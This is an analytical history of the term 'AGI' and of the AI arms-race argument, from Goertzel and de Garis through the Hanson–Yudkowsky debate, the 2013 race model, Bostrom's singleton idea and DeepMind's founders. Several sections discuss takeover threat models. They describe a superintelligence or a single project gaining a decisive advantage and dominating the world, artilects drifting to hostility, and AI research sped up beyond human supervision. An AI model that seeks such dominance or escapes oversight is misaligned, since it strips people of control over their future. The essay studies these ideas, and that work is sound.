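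Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, Kurzweil's term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of programs like the chess champion Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real intelligence is completely general.

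Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Goertzel says he learned of this only years after choosing his title, and he later met Gubrud at an AGI conference. The evidence that the two coinages were independent is Goertzel's memory, and Gubrud's paper was circulating on the Extropians list by 1999, so Legg could have seen the phrase and forgotten it. But Gubrud used it in passing, and the link with IQ testing is enough to explain the wording. Gubrud was interested in economies and armies, while Goertzel wanted to distinguish general AI from programs built for one task. The term's first appearance in a paper about arms races therefore does little to explain why people now use it when they talk about an arms race.

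Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* covered projects including the editors' own Novamente AI Engine, according to the publisher's page. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the book to 2007, though Goertzel's post gives 2005.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said his main motive was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, although he also hoped to help other people's. He needed an organiser and found one in the life-extension movement. Bruce Klein, the founder of the Immortality Institute, visited Goertzel in Maryland to film him for a documentary, and Goertzel persuaded him that AGI would be a good way to solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried to find investors, failed, and decided that AGI needed a better reputation first.

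Goertzel and Klein held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. They charged nothing and paid the costs themselves, mostly with Klein's money. At the workshop, Goertzel discovered that many AI researchers had ambitions to build AGI, and some had projects underway, but had kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and it became an annual event.

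Here an online community did contribute to professional research, and the link is easy to trace. The community supplied a capable organiser with a reason to care. Goertzel kept the conferences open to every approach to AGI and deliberately avoided building them on any earlier school. He told Muehlhauser about the book, the workshop and the conferences, but did not mention the AGI discussion list he had started in 2004. For publicity the organisers used a separate mailing list, which they compiled partly by searching other conferences' websites for people who had written related papers. Goertzel thought his efforts had had a serious impact, but acknowledged that nobody can know how the field would have developed without them.

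By spring 2012 the term had reached the mainstream profession's magazine, which published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The paper's co-authors included Goertzel and J. Storrs Hall, a former moderator of the newsgroup sci.nanotech.

### De Garis and the artilects

Hugo de Garis, a former theoretical physicist who built what he called artificial brains, regularly attended these conferences. He had been writing about superintelligence since before the Extropians list existed. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay written in May 1989, he asked whether people or "artilects", his contraction of "artificial intellects", would be the dominant species. The subtitle refers to "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", which is nearly Good's phrase, but the references do not include Good.

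The essay is mostly about machines that experiment on their own design. De Garis accepted that people could build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he worried about machines that make random changes to themselves and keep the ones that work. Such a machine needs a standard for deciding which changes work, and it has no higher standard by which to judge its highest one. In biology the standard is survival, and he suspected that artilects might have no alternative. Their "moral circuits" could then change until they felt no sympathy for people, and people would not be intelligent enough to predict this. He thought Asimov's laws useless for such machines for the same reason.

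This depends on the artilect being willing to risk changing its own goals. If it would protect them instead, as Yudkowsky later argued, an artilect that started out kind might stay that way, but any initial hostility would also persist.

De Garis doubted that any world state would exist in time to enforce a ban. He expected military powers to argue that they could not stop "in case the 'other side' creates smarter 'soldier robots'", and to keep funding the research until it was too late. He did not name the Soviet Union, but most readers in 1989 would have thought of it. Like Gubrud eight years later, he saw this rivalry as a reason for international authority, and he called for a "skeleton world government" within a generation.

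De Garis thought that even a successful ban would not end the dispute, because some people would consider the ban a crime against evolution. He called them Cosmists, since they would want artilects to spread through the cosmos, and called their opponents Terras (later Terrans), who wanted humans to remain dominant on Earth. He considered sending the Cosmists to build artilects on a distant planet, but pointed out that the artilects might come back.

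The 1990 essay describes artilects as "superbeings". It mentions gods only in its bibliography, which lists "Forging the Gods", a chapter from Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI. De Garis's book manuscript *The Artilect War* (2001) defines an artilect as a "godlike massively intelligent machine". De Garis, then at Utah State University, wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with "religious awe" and kept him working despite the possible consequences. He expected Cosmists to find artilects worthy of worship.

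But de Garis did not promise that artilects would rescue people. He thought they might help people, ignore them, or swat them like mosquitoes. The same comparison with God had made den Otter want to stop everyone else, but de Garis felt both awe and fear and kept building. Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* contrasted him with Bill Joy, whose work was only indirectly related to the technologies he warned about, and called de Garis a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions".

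A shorter paper of the same title, de Garis's *The Artilect War* on the website of the AGI conferences, contains the calculation behind the word "godlike":

- A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry at most 10 signals a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bits a second.
- A handheld object has about 10²⁴ atoms. If each stores one bit and can switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the object processes 10³⁹ bits a second, which de Garis gives as roughly 10⁴⁰.
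- On his figures the object is 10²⁴ times faster than a brain, and a computer the size of an asteroid would be 10³⁶ times faster.

De Garis expected such storage by about 2020, but no handheld device has come close. His step from speed to intelligence is even weaker. He observed that the best supercomputers of the time nearly matched his figure for the brain but were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He relied on neuroscience to supply the missing principles, so his huge ratios measure how fast a machine might switch bits, not how intelligent it would be.

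### A war between beliefs

In the forecast that made de Garis known, household robots become cleverer every year until their owners become afraid. Political parties form around the question of whether to build artilects. Opponents assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn down factories. The Terrans plan to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose any fight. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves. A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to avoid the conflict by turning themselves into artilects, but the Terrans see them as more of the enemy.

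De Garis's reasoning resembles Gubrud's explanation of why two equally armed countries might attack each other, but his two sides are divided by their beliefs about the future and could live on the same street. He compared the split to the one between capitalists and communists. He expected a global government by mid-century, and expected the Terrans to seize it in a coup.

De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). This extrapolation presupposes another great war and is no evidence that artilects would cause it. He also asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60. He thought such an even split would make the war more bitter. But people who attend a talk about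 artilects are a poor sample of humanity, and their votes don't show whether they would kill over the question.

In de Garis's scenario, national rivalry comes earlier and explains why nobody stops building smarter machines in time. In the 2001 manuscript, he predicted half a century of growing rivalry between the United States and China, in which neither defence ministry could risk letting the other build more intelligent soldier robots. The conference paper repeated the point and added that China would overtake the United States as the dominant power. So by 2001 de Garis was naming the two countries that dominate talk of an AI race today. However, he described a contest for better weapons. He thought an artilect might kill everyone, and he did not argue that whichever country built the first one would rule the other.

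### China first

De Garis worked in China from 2006 to 2010, according to *Countdown to Gigadeath*, a polemical blog post, first at Wuhan University and then as head of an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University. His team there included Goertzel as a co-author. *The China-Brain Project* (2009), by de Garis, Shi and colleagues, reported a budget of 10.5 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, for the four years from 2008. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had spent several hundred times as much. The team planned to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 small neural networks one at a time on special hardware, then connect them by hand into a "brain" that would control a two-legged robot.

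De Garis did urge China to take the lead, though in a race for a market. The technology blogger David Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, quoted him as saying that China "should now aim to start leading the world" by dominating the artificial brain industry. De Garis, who was running a Chinese project at the time, expected this to be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, because everyone would want a robot that could wash the dishes and mind the children. One of Wood's readers was reminded of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book on the Fifth Generation project, which had made him envy the Japanese when he read it as a teenager. He wondered which rising power would launch the next revolutionary AI project after China.

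Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to check de Garis's stories. He reported his findings on 26 July in *Will China Build AGI First?* (Goertzel, 2009). He listed China's advantages as a growing economy, strong mathematical education, cheap skilled labour and a central government that could move money quickly. China had also never had an "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith in AI, so officials there were not especially suspicious of the subject. He also saw obstacles, including narrow university courses, little experience of managing complex software projects, a reluctance to criticise senior colleagues, and isolation from foreign researchers. He concluded that China might "leapfrog ahead of other nations in the race to create AGI" if it attracted enough foreign experts. He had a personal interest in the answer, because he was considering spending a semester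 a year there.

Goertzel then asked himself whether a Chinese lead worried him as a citizen of the United States and Brazil, and answered, "Not really." He did worry about any government controlling the first AGI for its own narrow ends. He proposed publishing the code, as he was doing with his own project, OpenCog, so that AGI would belong to researchers everywhere. This would prevent a government from keeping the design secret, but the government with the most computers and the best engineers could still make the most use of it. Goertzel accepted that China could gain a substantial lead in expertise even if all the code was public.

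In the comments under the post, Goertzel answered members of the public who took the subject seriously. A reader called TransAlchemy feared open development more than government control, because openness would make the internet AGI's "womb". Goertzel replied that trusting a secret elite to build AGI was like believing that the best government is a benevolent dictatorship. A man who had lived in China for most of 25 years doubted that its programmers were creative enough, and Goertzel said that the students he met had seemed uncreative to him too until he got to know them.

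Another reader, Adam, asked whether the China-Brain Project had any plan to make its AGI nice. He pictured the cartoon moose Bullwinkle promising to pull a god out of a hat and producing a roaring "god-agi-artillect". He also said the Chinese government's secrecy scared him a little. Goertzel replied that OpenCog's system of motivations gave him a methodical way to handle Friendliness, though not a guaranteed one, and that he disliked some things about the American government too. A reader with a background in philosophy argued that a moral machine would sometimes kill, since killing is sometimes right, and that exterminating humanity might be right under some moral theories. Goertzel answered that moral philosophers were already involved and had not solved the problem.

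Although these readers had been told plainly that China might win, nobody in the thread said that the United States must therefore build AGI first. They mostly asked about secrecy, safety and the quality of the programmers. A dozen comments from people who chose to post cannot represent the wider public.

*Countdown to Gigadeath* suggests that de Garis may have mattered most for his influence on Chinese technology culture. The post shows that he and Goertzel worked in China, and it quotes Chinese researchers who welcome superintelligence. It does not connect those researchers to either man, and they could have encountered the idea by reading Vinge or Kurzweil.

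### A Sputnik for AGI

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said that seven years were left, but The New Atlantis (2009) noted his caveat that the ten-year estimate held only if people really tried. Goertzel's *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* (October 2010) proposed building an "AGI toddler" first, then teaching it, studying it and using it as a platform for going further. One test he had in mind was whether a robot or virtual character could respond sensibly to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks."

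According to *AGI Sputnik Moment*, by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka, Goertzel coined that phrase in a 2011 interview for a demonstration that convinces the public and possible funders that AGI is feasible. He wanted one partly to get funding for OpenCog. The phrase refers to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which led both superpowers to fund space programmes for years. However, the entry states that the analogy "is not meant to imply government funding", so it is hard to read the original phrase as a call for a national programme. Sputnik alarmed Americans because a rival had launched it, but Goertzel's analogy was mainly about the funding that followed.

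Goertzel and Pitt (2012) returned to national rivalry in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where they considered whether governments could ban AGI. They now defined the Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes the prospect of useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". They argued that some countries might then ban the research, but others would continue because the benefits were so large. The technology would advance quickly during slow diplomatic negotiations, putting the countries still working on it further ahead. Cheating would also be harder to catch than with nuclear weapons, whose tests other countries can detect from a distance.

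Goertzel and Pitt saw no better prospects for a ban before the Sputnik moment. They argued that nobody would give up a modern search engine for the AltaVista of 1997 because language processing might be a step towards AGI, and that banks would keep their trading programs as long as foreign competitors had them. Regulators would also need to tell harmless AI from the beginnings of AGI, and a workshop where a dozen AGI experts discussed such tests had reached no definitive conclusion. However, a government would not need a test of general intelligence if it could limit something easier to measure, such as computing power. Goertzel and Pitt did accept that there might be time for treaties if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

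Their position meant that Goertzel was trying to bring about the event after which, by his own argument, no one could stop AGI. He argued that delay would be worse, and he and Pitt recommended developing AGI and its ethics together as soon as possible, before better infrastructure allowed people who cared less about ethics to "rush ahead with brute force approaches". Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against Joy, but he wanted the theory of safety to come first. Goertzel and Pitt thought a guarantee of Friendliness was probably unattainable and expected to learn about safety by building AGI systems.

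Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, reported a survey of experts at the 2009 AGI conference. The experts were sceptical that massive funding would have much effect, especially if it went to only a few approaches, as it might in a single national project. Their doubts are easier to believe because they stood to gain more than most from such funding.

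## How the race argument became a formal theory, 2008–2014

Between 2008 and 2014, the race argument moved from mailing lists into academic papers, largely through people who had already argued about it online. Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Hanson was teaching economics in Virginia. Yudkowsky was still at the Singularity Institute, where Carl Shulman had joined him. The main paper of the period, from 2013, shows its connection to the lists by citing Good and Yudkowsky and thanking Sandberg for helpful discussions.

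### Could one project outrun the world?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single project could pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, noted that engineers use computers to design better computers, yet no country had turned a lead in computing into control of the world. He thought one reason was that a company with better software still buys its chips and electricity from outside suppliers and cannot improve those itself. A nanotechnology group might make its own factories and energy, so its improvements would build on one another inside the group.

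He did not think that self-copying machines alone would decide a race. If one of 100 groups succeeded a week before the others, its machines might cover the Earth in two days, but the group would still have to design its weapons, a point Billy Brown had made in 1999. Machines would also become self-copying gradually, making a quarter of their own parts, then half, then nearly all, so if 25 countries were racing, none would suddenly gain the whole advantage. This view was more cautious than the one he had taken on the Extropians list in 1999.

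The lead matters more when the technology speeds up research itself. Yudkowsky imagined a race to upload human researchers in a world that already has nanotechnology, with one team a day ahead:

- The first working uploads think 10,000 times faster than people, so an hour gives them about a year of thinking. They use it to reach 100,000 times human speed.
- The next hour gives them more than ten years, which they use to reach a million times human speed and start improving their intelligence.
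- After two hours, the team has done over a decade of work, and its rivals are still 22 hours from their first success.

These calculations assume that research consists mostly of thinking. One reader asked how much of research is waiting for simulations and physical experiments, and whether faster minds would get results from a particle accelerator any sooner. Another, Rasmus Faber, pointed out that if intelligence has an upper limit, a team with a 30-minute lead reaches it only 30 minutes earlier. Someone replied that half an hour at the limit could be long enough to break into the rivals' computers and wipe their work.

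Yudkowsky thought somebody would use such powerful computers to build a hostile AI by brute force before this future could happen. He expected an AI race to be even less stable than an uploading race, because single insights could open larger gaps and AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade improvements. He also applied the argument to countries. Like Gubrud in 1997, he worried about what would happen to nuclear deterrence if the United States and Russia each believed that the other was close to self-copying nanotechnology.

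Hanson doubted that any project would gain such a lead. In a post called "Total Tech Wars", he also objected to describing a technology as winner-takes-all, because the description can produce a conflict whether or not it is accurate. He argued that people will refuse to cooperate, and will put everything they have into growing and fighting, if they believe that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is the other's loss.

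Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, replied that whether a technology is winner-takes-all is a fact about the technology, not a moral position. He used the term for a technology that tends to give one group the option of controlling the world. He added that the group might not take that option, and that people who saw the danger coming might sign agreements and enforce them by inspecting one another's code. He asked what Hanson would do if such a technology turned out to be possible. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to make his side win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too early, since the obvious next question was how to avoid a war in that situation.

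Hanson was more exact in the comments, where he wrote that a project telling everyone its AI will take over the world sounds like "a declaration of total war". He accepted that the project might feel forced into it by rivals with the same plan, and that under Yudkowsky's assumptions he might join it himself. But if new AIs cannot easily take over, announcing such a plan could cause serious conflict for nothing. That December, Hanson added that many people would see the attempt as an act of war even if the AI was supposed to take everyone's wishes into account. A reader quoted this comment under another of Yudkowsky's posts, *What I Think, If Not Why*, and pointed to the shutdown rule in Yudkowsky's 2004 design. But that rule operates only once the AI is running, and people who fear the AI have to decide before then whether to attack the project.

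Both men could be right, because one project might be able to outpace the others, and telling people so might still make them more dangerous to one another.

### The discussion at West Point

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, spurred him to think further about the paper's ideas. He later discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Someone there asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI or of "AI+", Chalmers's term for AI that exceeds human intelligence.

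In a footnote, Chalmers reports a consensus that the US government would not try to prevent the creation of AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. AI+ is his term for AI more intelligent than humans. He adds that an arms race might follow once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do. On this reasoning, AI+ would be risky for the United States, but AI+ created by another country, such as China, would be far riskier.

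This is the clearest documented route from the online community to the American armed forces in these years, running from the Singularity Institute's conference through the philosopher David Chalmers to a group of cadets. But Chalmers does not suggest that he taught them to reason this way. De Garis had predicted in 1989 that military powers would refuse to stop because they feared the other side, and soldiers trained in Cold War history could easily have thought of it without the online community. Cadets also do not set policy, and a footnote about one conversation cannot show what the Pentagon believed.

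### Why states might cut caution, and when they might agree not to

Racing to build AI before China makes little sense as a way to protect Americans if a hurried American AI could kill everyone. Shulman, who had given a conference paper on arms control and intelligence explosions in Spain in 2009, examined this problem with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. Their extended abstract, "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions" (2011), compared a race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons.

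They worried mainly that a government with sole access to advanced AI for a few months could use it to speed up all its research. Those few months could leave its rivals many generations of technology behind. A lead of one generation is unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear power, but a lead of many generations might. They worried less about robot weapons, because a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older arms, including nuclear ones.

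Shulman and Armstrong listed the years the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb (1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964) as evidence that leads of this length are realistic. They noted that the Soviet Union had benefited from extensive espionage and that Britain had taken part in the American project. The comparison may overstate how long an AI lead would last, because a country that stole the bomb's design still had to spend years producing plutonium or enriched uranium, while a country that steals a finished program needs only enough computers to run it.

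Shulman and Armstrong found less guidance in nuclear history on the risk of accidents. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the whole atmosphere and calculated that this was extremely improbable. Leaders therefore never had to weigh a decisive weapon against a substantial chance of killing everyone. They might have to with AI, because a system could seem harmless while weak enough to test and become dangerous only after improving itself.

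An accident would hurt every country, but the benefits of finishing first would go mostly to the winner. Each government would therefore have a reason to accept more danger than all of them together would choose. For example, a government could speed up research by giving its AI more computing power to think faster or run as more copies, but people could then no longer supervise the research in detail. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the governments most optimistic or careless about the risk to take the lead, which would make the winner likely to be a country that had underestimated the danger.

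They thought countries had better reasons to agree on limits than in the case of nuclear weapons. Other countries can deter a new nuclear power, but a single intelligence explosion could threaten everyone, by accident or through military domination. But, like Goertzel and Pitt a year later, they expected cheating to be harder to catch than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. A government that cheated and succeeded could also ignore any later punishment.

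Shulman and Armstrong believed that an outright ban would require strong evidence of a very high near-term risk, since ordinary AI brings large benefits. They saw more promise in an agreement to develop AI carefully and share what it produced. They also suggested that early AI systems might give some countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, and that those countries could then enforce safety rules and "go slow". This would be closer to control by the leading countries than to an agreement among equals, and it could happen only if the early part of the race had gone well.

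### The 2013 model

The first reader to comment on the abstract asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too, and gave IBM as an example. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a mathematical model that covers both cases, because its competitors are simply "teams". It has these parts:

- *Capability* (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
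- *Safety* (*s*) is the level of precaution that the team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- *Score* is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and wins, so precautions cost a team speed.
- *Chance of disaster* is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- *Enmity* (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

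Teams' capabilities range up to µ, so a higher µ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner when µ is 10, but it nearly always can when µ is 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The answer depends on what the teams know. For *n* teams, the safety levels are as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

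- *No information.* Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team chooses *s* = µ ÷ (*en*).
- *Private information.* Each team knows only its own capability, and chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1).
- *Public information.* Everyone knows every capability. The most capable team wins and chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, and *e* is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and Team B has 0.8.

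With no information, both teams choose 2 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1, or complete safety. A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.2, so A wins and there is no disaster. Neither team can expect to gain by choosing less safety, because neither knows how strong it is. By lowering its safety to 0.9, a team would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But a win would then avoid disaster only 90% of the time, so the team's expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.494.

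With private information, *en* − *e* + 1 is 2, so each team sets its safety at half its capability. A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.4. A's score is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. A knows only that B's score could be anything from 0 to 1, so if A chooses safety *s*, its chance of winning is 1.2 − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s* × (1.2 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 0.6.

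With public information, A knows it leads by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is now 60%. If A tried to stay at 0.6, B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. B would do it because it values A's success at 0, so even a small chance of its own success is worth more to it. When A is at 0.4, B cannot get ahead even by dropping every precaution.

The same team wins each time, but the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60% as the teams learn more. The table shows this chance averaged over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ still at 2.

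| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Private information | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Public information | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except under private information when µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. Public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. Having no information is never more dangerous than having either kind.

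Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations and groups, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Because of their result about information, they also suggested that teams should sometimes keep their progress secret, though they conceded that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Secrecy would also rule out the inspections that Shulman and Armstrong thought an arms-control agreement needed. The model cannot show whether the benefit of secrecy outweighs these harms, because its teams have no way to make an agreement.

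The paper acknowledges several simplifications. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to its success, and knowledge is either perfect or absent. The paper describes complete ignorance of one's own ability as close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Other assumptions matter more. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though a team may need some safety research to make its AI useful at all. In the model, teams choose once and cannot pause. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real laboratories or governments, so the percentages show whether the danger rises or falls but are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, which Hanson had disputed in 2008.

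### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defended that assumption at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Whether a project gains this advantage depends mainly on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, which is the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

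If the leading project is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a week, that project finishes before any other has started. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects will be partway through it at the same time, and a six-month lead may hardly matter. Bostrom judged from nuclear weapons and rockets that leads of months or a few years are normal, and he thought a takeoff was more likely to last anywhere from minutes to years than to last decades. He therefore expected one project to end up in control, unless the projects had joined forces beforehand.

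A project could have such an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom found this precedent only somewhat reassuring, because human leaders hold back partly because they fear failure and partly because they depend on other people to carry out their orders. A superintelligence might be surer of the result and need no one's cooperation.

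A project that did use its advantage could form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. This could be an AI or a democratic world government. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, Shulman noted that Bostrom's examples even included a shared moral code with some means of defending itself. A reader named Russell replied that the world already had a singleton by that definition. He was right that the term is too broad for us to judge whether a singleton is good without knowing what kind it is. People who fear a race for AI are afraid that one group will take control without the consent of the rest, which would not happen under a treaty among all countries.

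Shulman also considered a singleton more flexible, since it can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can call back rival colonists who have spread through space. Another reader preferred competing powers "and lots of incidental casualties". He thought a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton, and that no one could ever remove a tyrant who had such technology.

Bostrom's argument is weakest where it moves from a head start to a growing lead. Nuclear tests show how long one country can stay ahead, but not that its lead will grow. Software companies buy one another's tools, hire one another's staff and copy one another's ideas, so much of what speeds up the leader also speeds up everyone else. To take over the world, a project would have to find improvements that only it could use, and find them faster than all its competitors combined. Bostrom says much less about why this would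 happen than about its consequences.

In his chapter on strategy, he uses the 2013 model to explain why competition is dangerous. He recommends collaboration rather than urging the right country or company to hurry to win, and he proposes that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity.

### Could the warning start the race?

Some months before the book came out, Brian Tomasik, an American writer on how to reduce suffering, asked whether it was wise to discuss the subject in public. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought governments would eventually take over AI research from companies such as Google, and called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility". He quoted the West Point footnote and, in a later version, a passage from Gubrud's 1997 paper on the need for a single global security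 system. By then there was a small literature on the idea of a national race, with references dating back to the period of the lists.

A friend had warned him that governments might start racing sooner if they took the idea seriously, which would leave less time for work on safety. Tomasik considered promoting international cooperation without mentioning AI. He decided that open discussion was probably not very risky, for these reasons among others:

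- Superpowerful AI was already familiar from popular films, so nobody could contain the basic idea.
- Governments cannot design inspections for a technology they do not understand.
- If they thought about the problem decades in advance, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic.
- A specific danger makes a more persuasive case for cooperation than a general wish for peace.

The argument about time is the most doubtful. It requires governments to respond to an early warning by negotiating, but the cadets and staff in the footnote he quoted had given a different response, even without any sign that a foreign project was close.

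Tomasik asked for advice in two private conversations before he posted a version of the essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky had founded. One reader was astonished that he had publicly posted an idea while asking whether anyone should discuss it publicly. Another answered that a forum post was hardly a campaign aimed at governments.

In the same thread, the economist James Miller posted scenes from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president tells his generals to proceed quickly because neither country can monitor the other's AI programme. In another, the president orders a thousand hydrogen bombs dropped on China, whose AI has an estimated 20% chance of exterminating humanity. He expects the war to give his own programmers a decade to make their AI safe. Miller's scenes take the reasoning in the formal papers to an extreme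 and turn the papers' "teams" into two named countries with a reason to attack.

Tomasik argued that alerting governments might have one benefit, because two countries can sign a treaty and monitor each other, while a dozen private developers would find it much harder to coordinate. A reader objected that governments have frightening aims of their own. Tomasik wanted his community to reach a careful consensus before anyone alerted governments, and he cited what Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can release an idea alone, the person who most underestimates the harm is likely to release it.

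## What reached the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, about three years before Tomasik was asking, in late 2013, whether to warn governments about a race for AI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly out of alarm at Google's lead, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021.

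These founders' links to the online communities vary widely in strength. Someone who wrote for the communities, or worked for one of their members, certainly encountered their ideas. A meeting or an investment proves contact but not agreement. A founder who names a book as an influence may be misremembering, though readers can compare the claim with what the founder did next. A shared word such as "singularity" is very weak evidence of a link.

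### Shane Legg

Of the founders, Legg has the strongest link to the early futurist communities. After working for Goertzel and giving him the term "artificial general intelligence", he wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland called "Machine Super Intelligence". The Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize, according to the Wikipedia entry *Shane Legg*. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title as his thesis to 50 people at a London meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that the climax was a slide describing a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg was then a researcher at University College London, where he met Hassabis the same year.

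Legg himself credits Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He told TIME in 2023 that more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer who had just read the book, he first put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He gave the same estimate in a 2011 interview on LessWrong and still held it in 2023. He read the book within a few years of working for Goertzel, and it would be hard even for Legg to say now whether the book or the job influenced him more. Kurzweil ran one of the forums, but his books sold widely, and readers could get the forecast from them without joining a list.

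Legg took seriously the Singularity Institute's worry that AGI would be dangerous, but he rejected its plan for building it safely. In 2009 he wrote that the institute seemed to think AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could build it safely. He compared this to betting everything on one heavily constrained horse, and expected it to fail. He wanted a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible. This is close to Goertzel's view that people would learn about safety by building AGI. Legg's plan depended on recognising serious progress early enough to change course, which Yudkowsky doubted anyone could do.

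At DeepMind, Legg brought up AGI and its risks with job applicants to "see how they react", because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels had sorted people similarly, though Legg could have come up with his test independently. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. By 2023, about 600 people, a quarter of the company's employees, belonged to a group Legg had started for discussing AGI. Colleagues who had never heard of SL4 could learn about its main concern from him.

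### Hassabis, Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Hassabis took a different route, from chess prodigy in North London to video game designer to a doctorate in neuroscience. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, which hosted an event for the book, Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on long interviews with Hassabis and follows his path to the race for AGI. Hassabis does use the communities' best-known word. In June 2026 he predicted that people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. The word was so common by then that his use of it is almost no evidence of where he got it.

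The online community did help Hassabis find an investor. In his 1999 charter for Singularitarians, Yudkowsky had asked for "Internet tycoons", and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. Thiel also funded the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, which began in 2006. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel and secured his backing at this conference.

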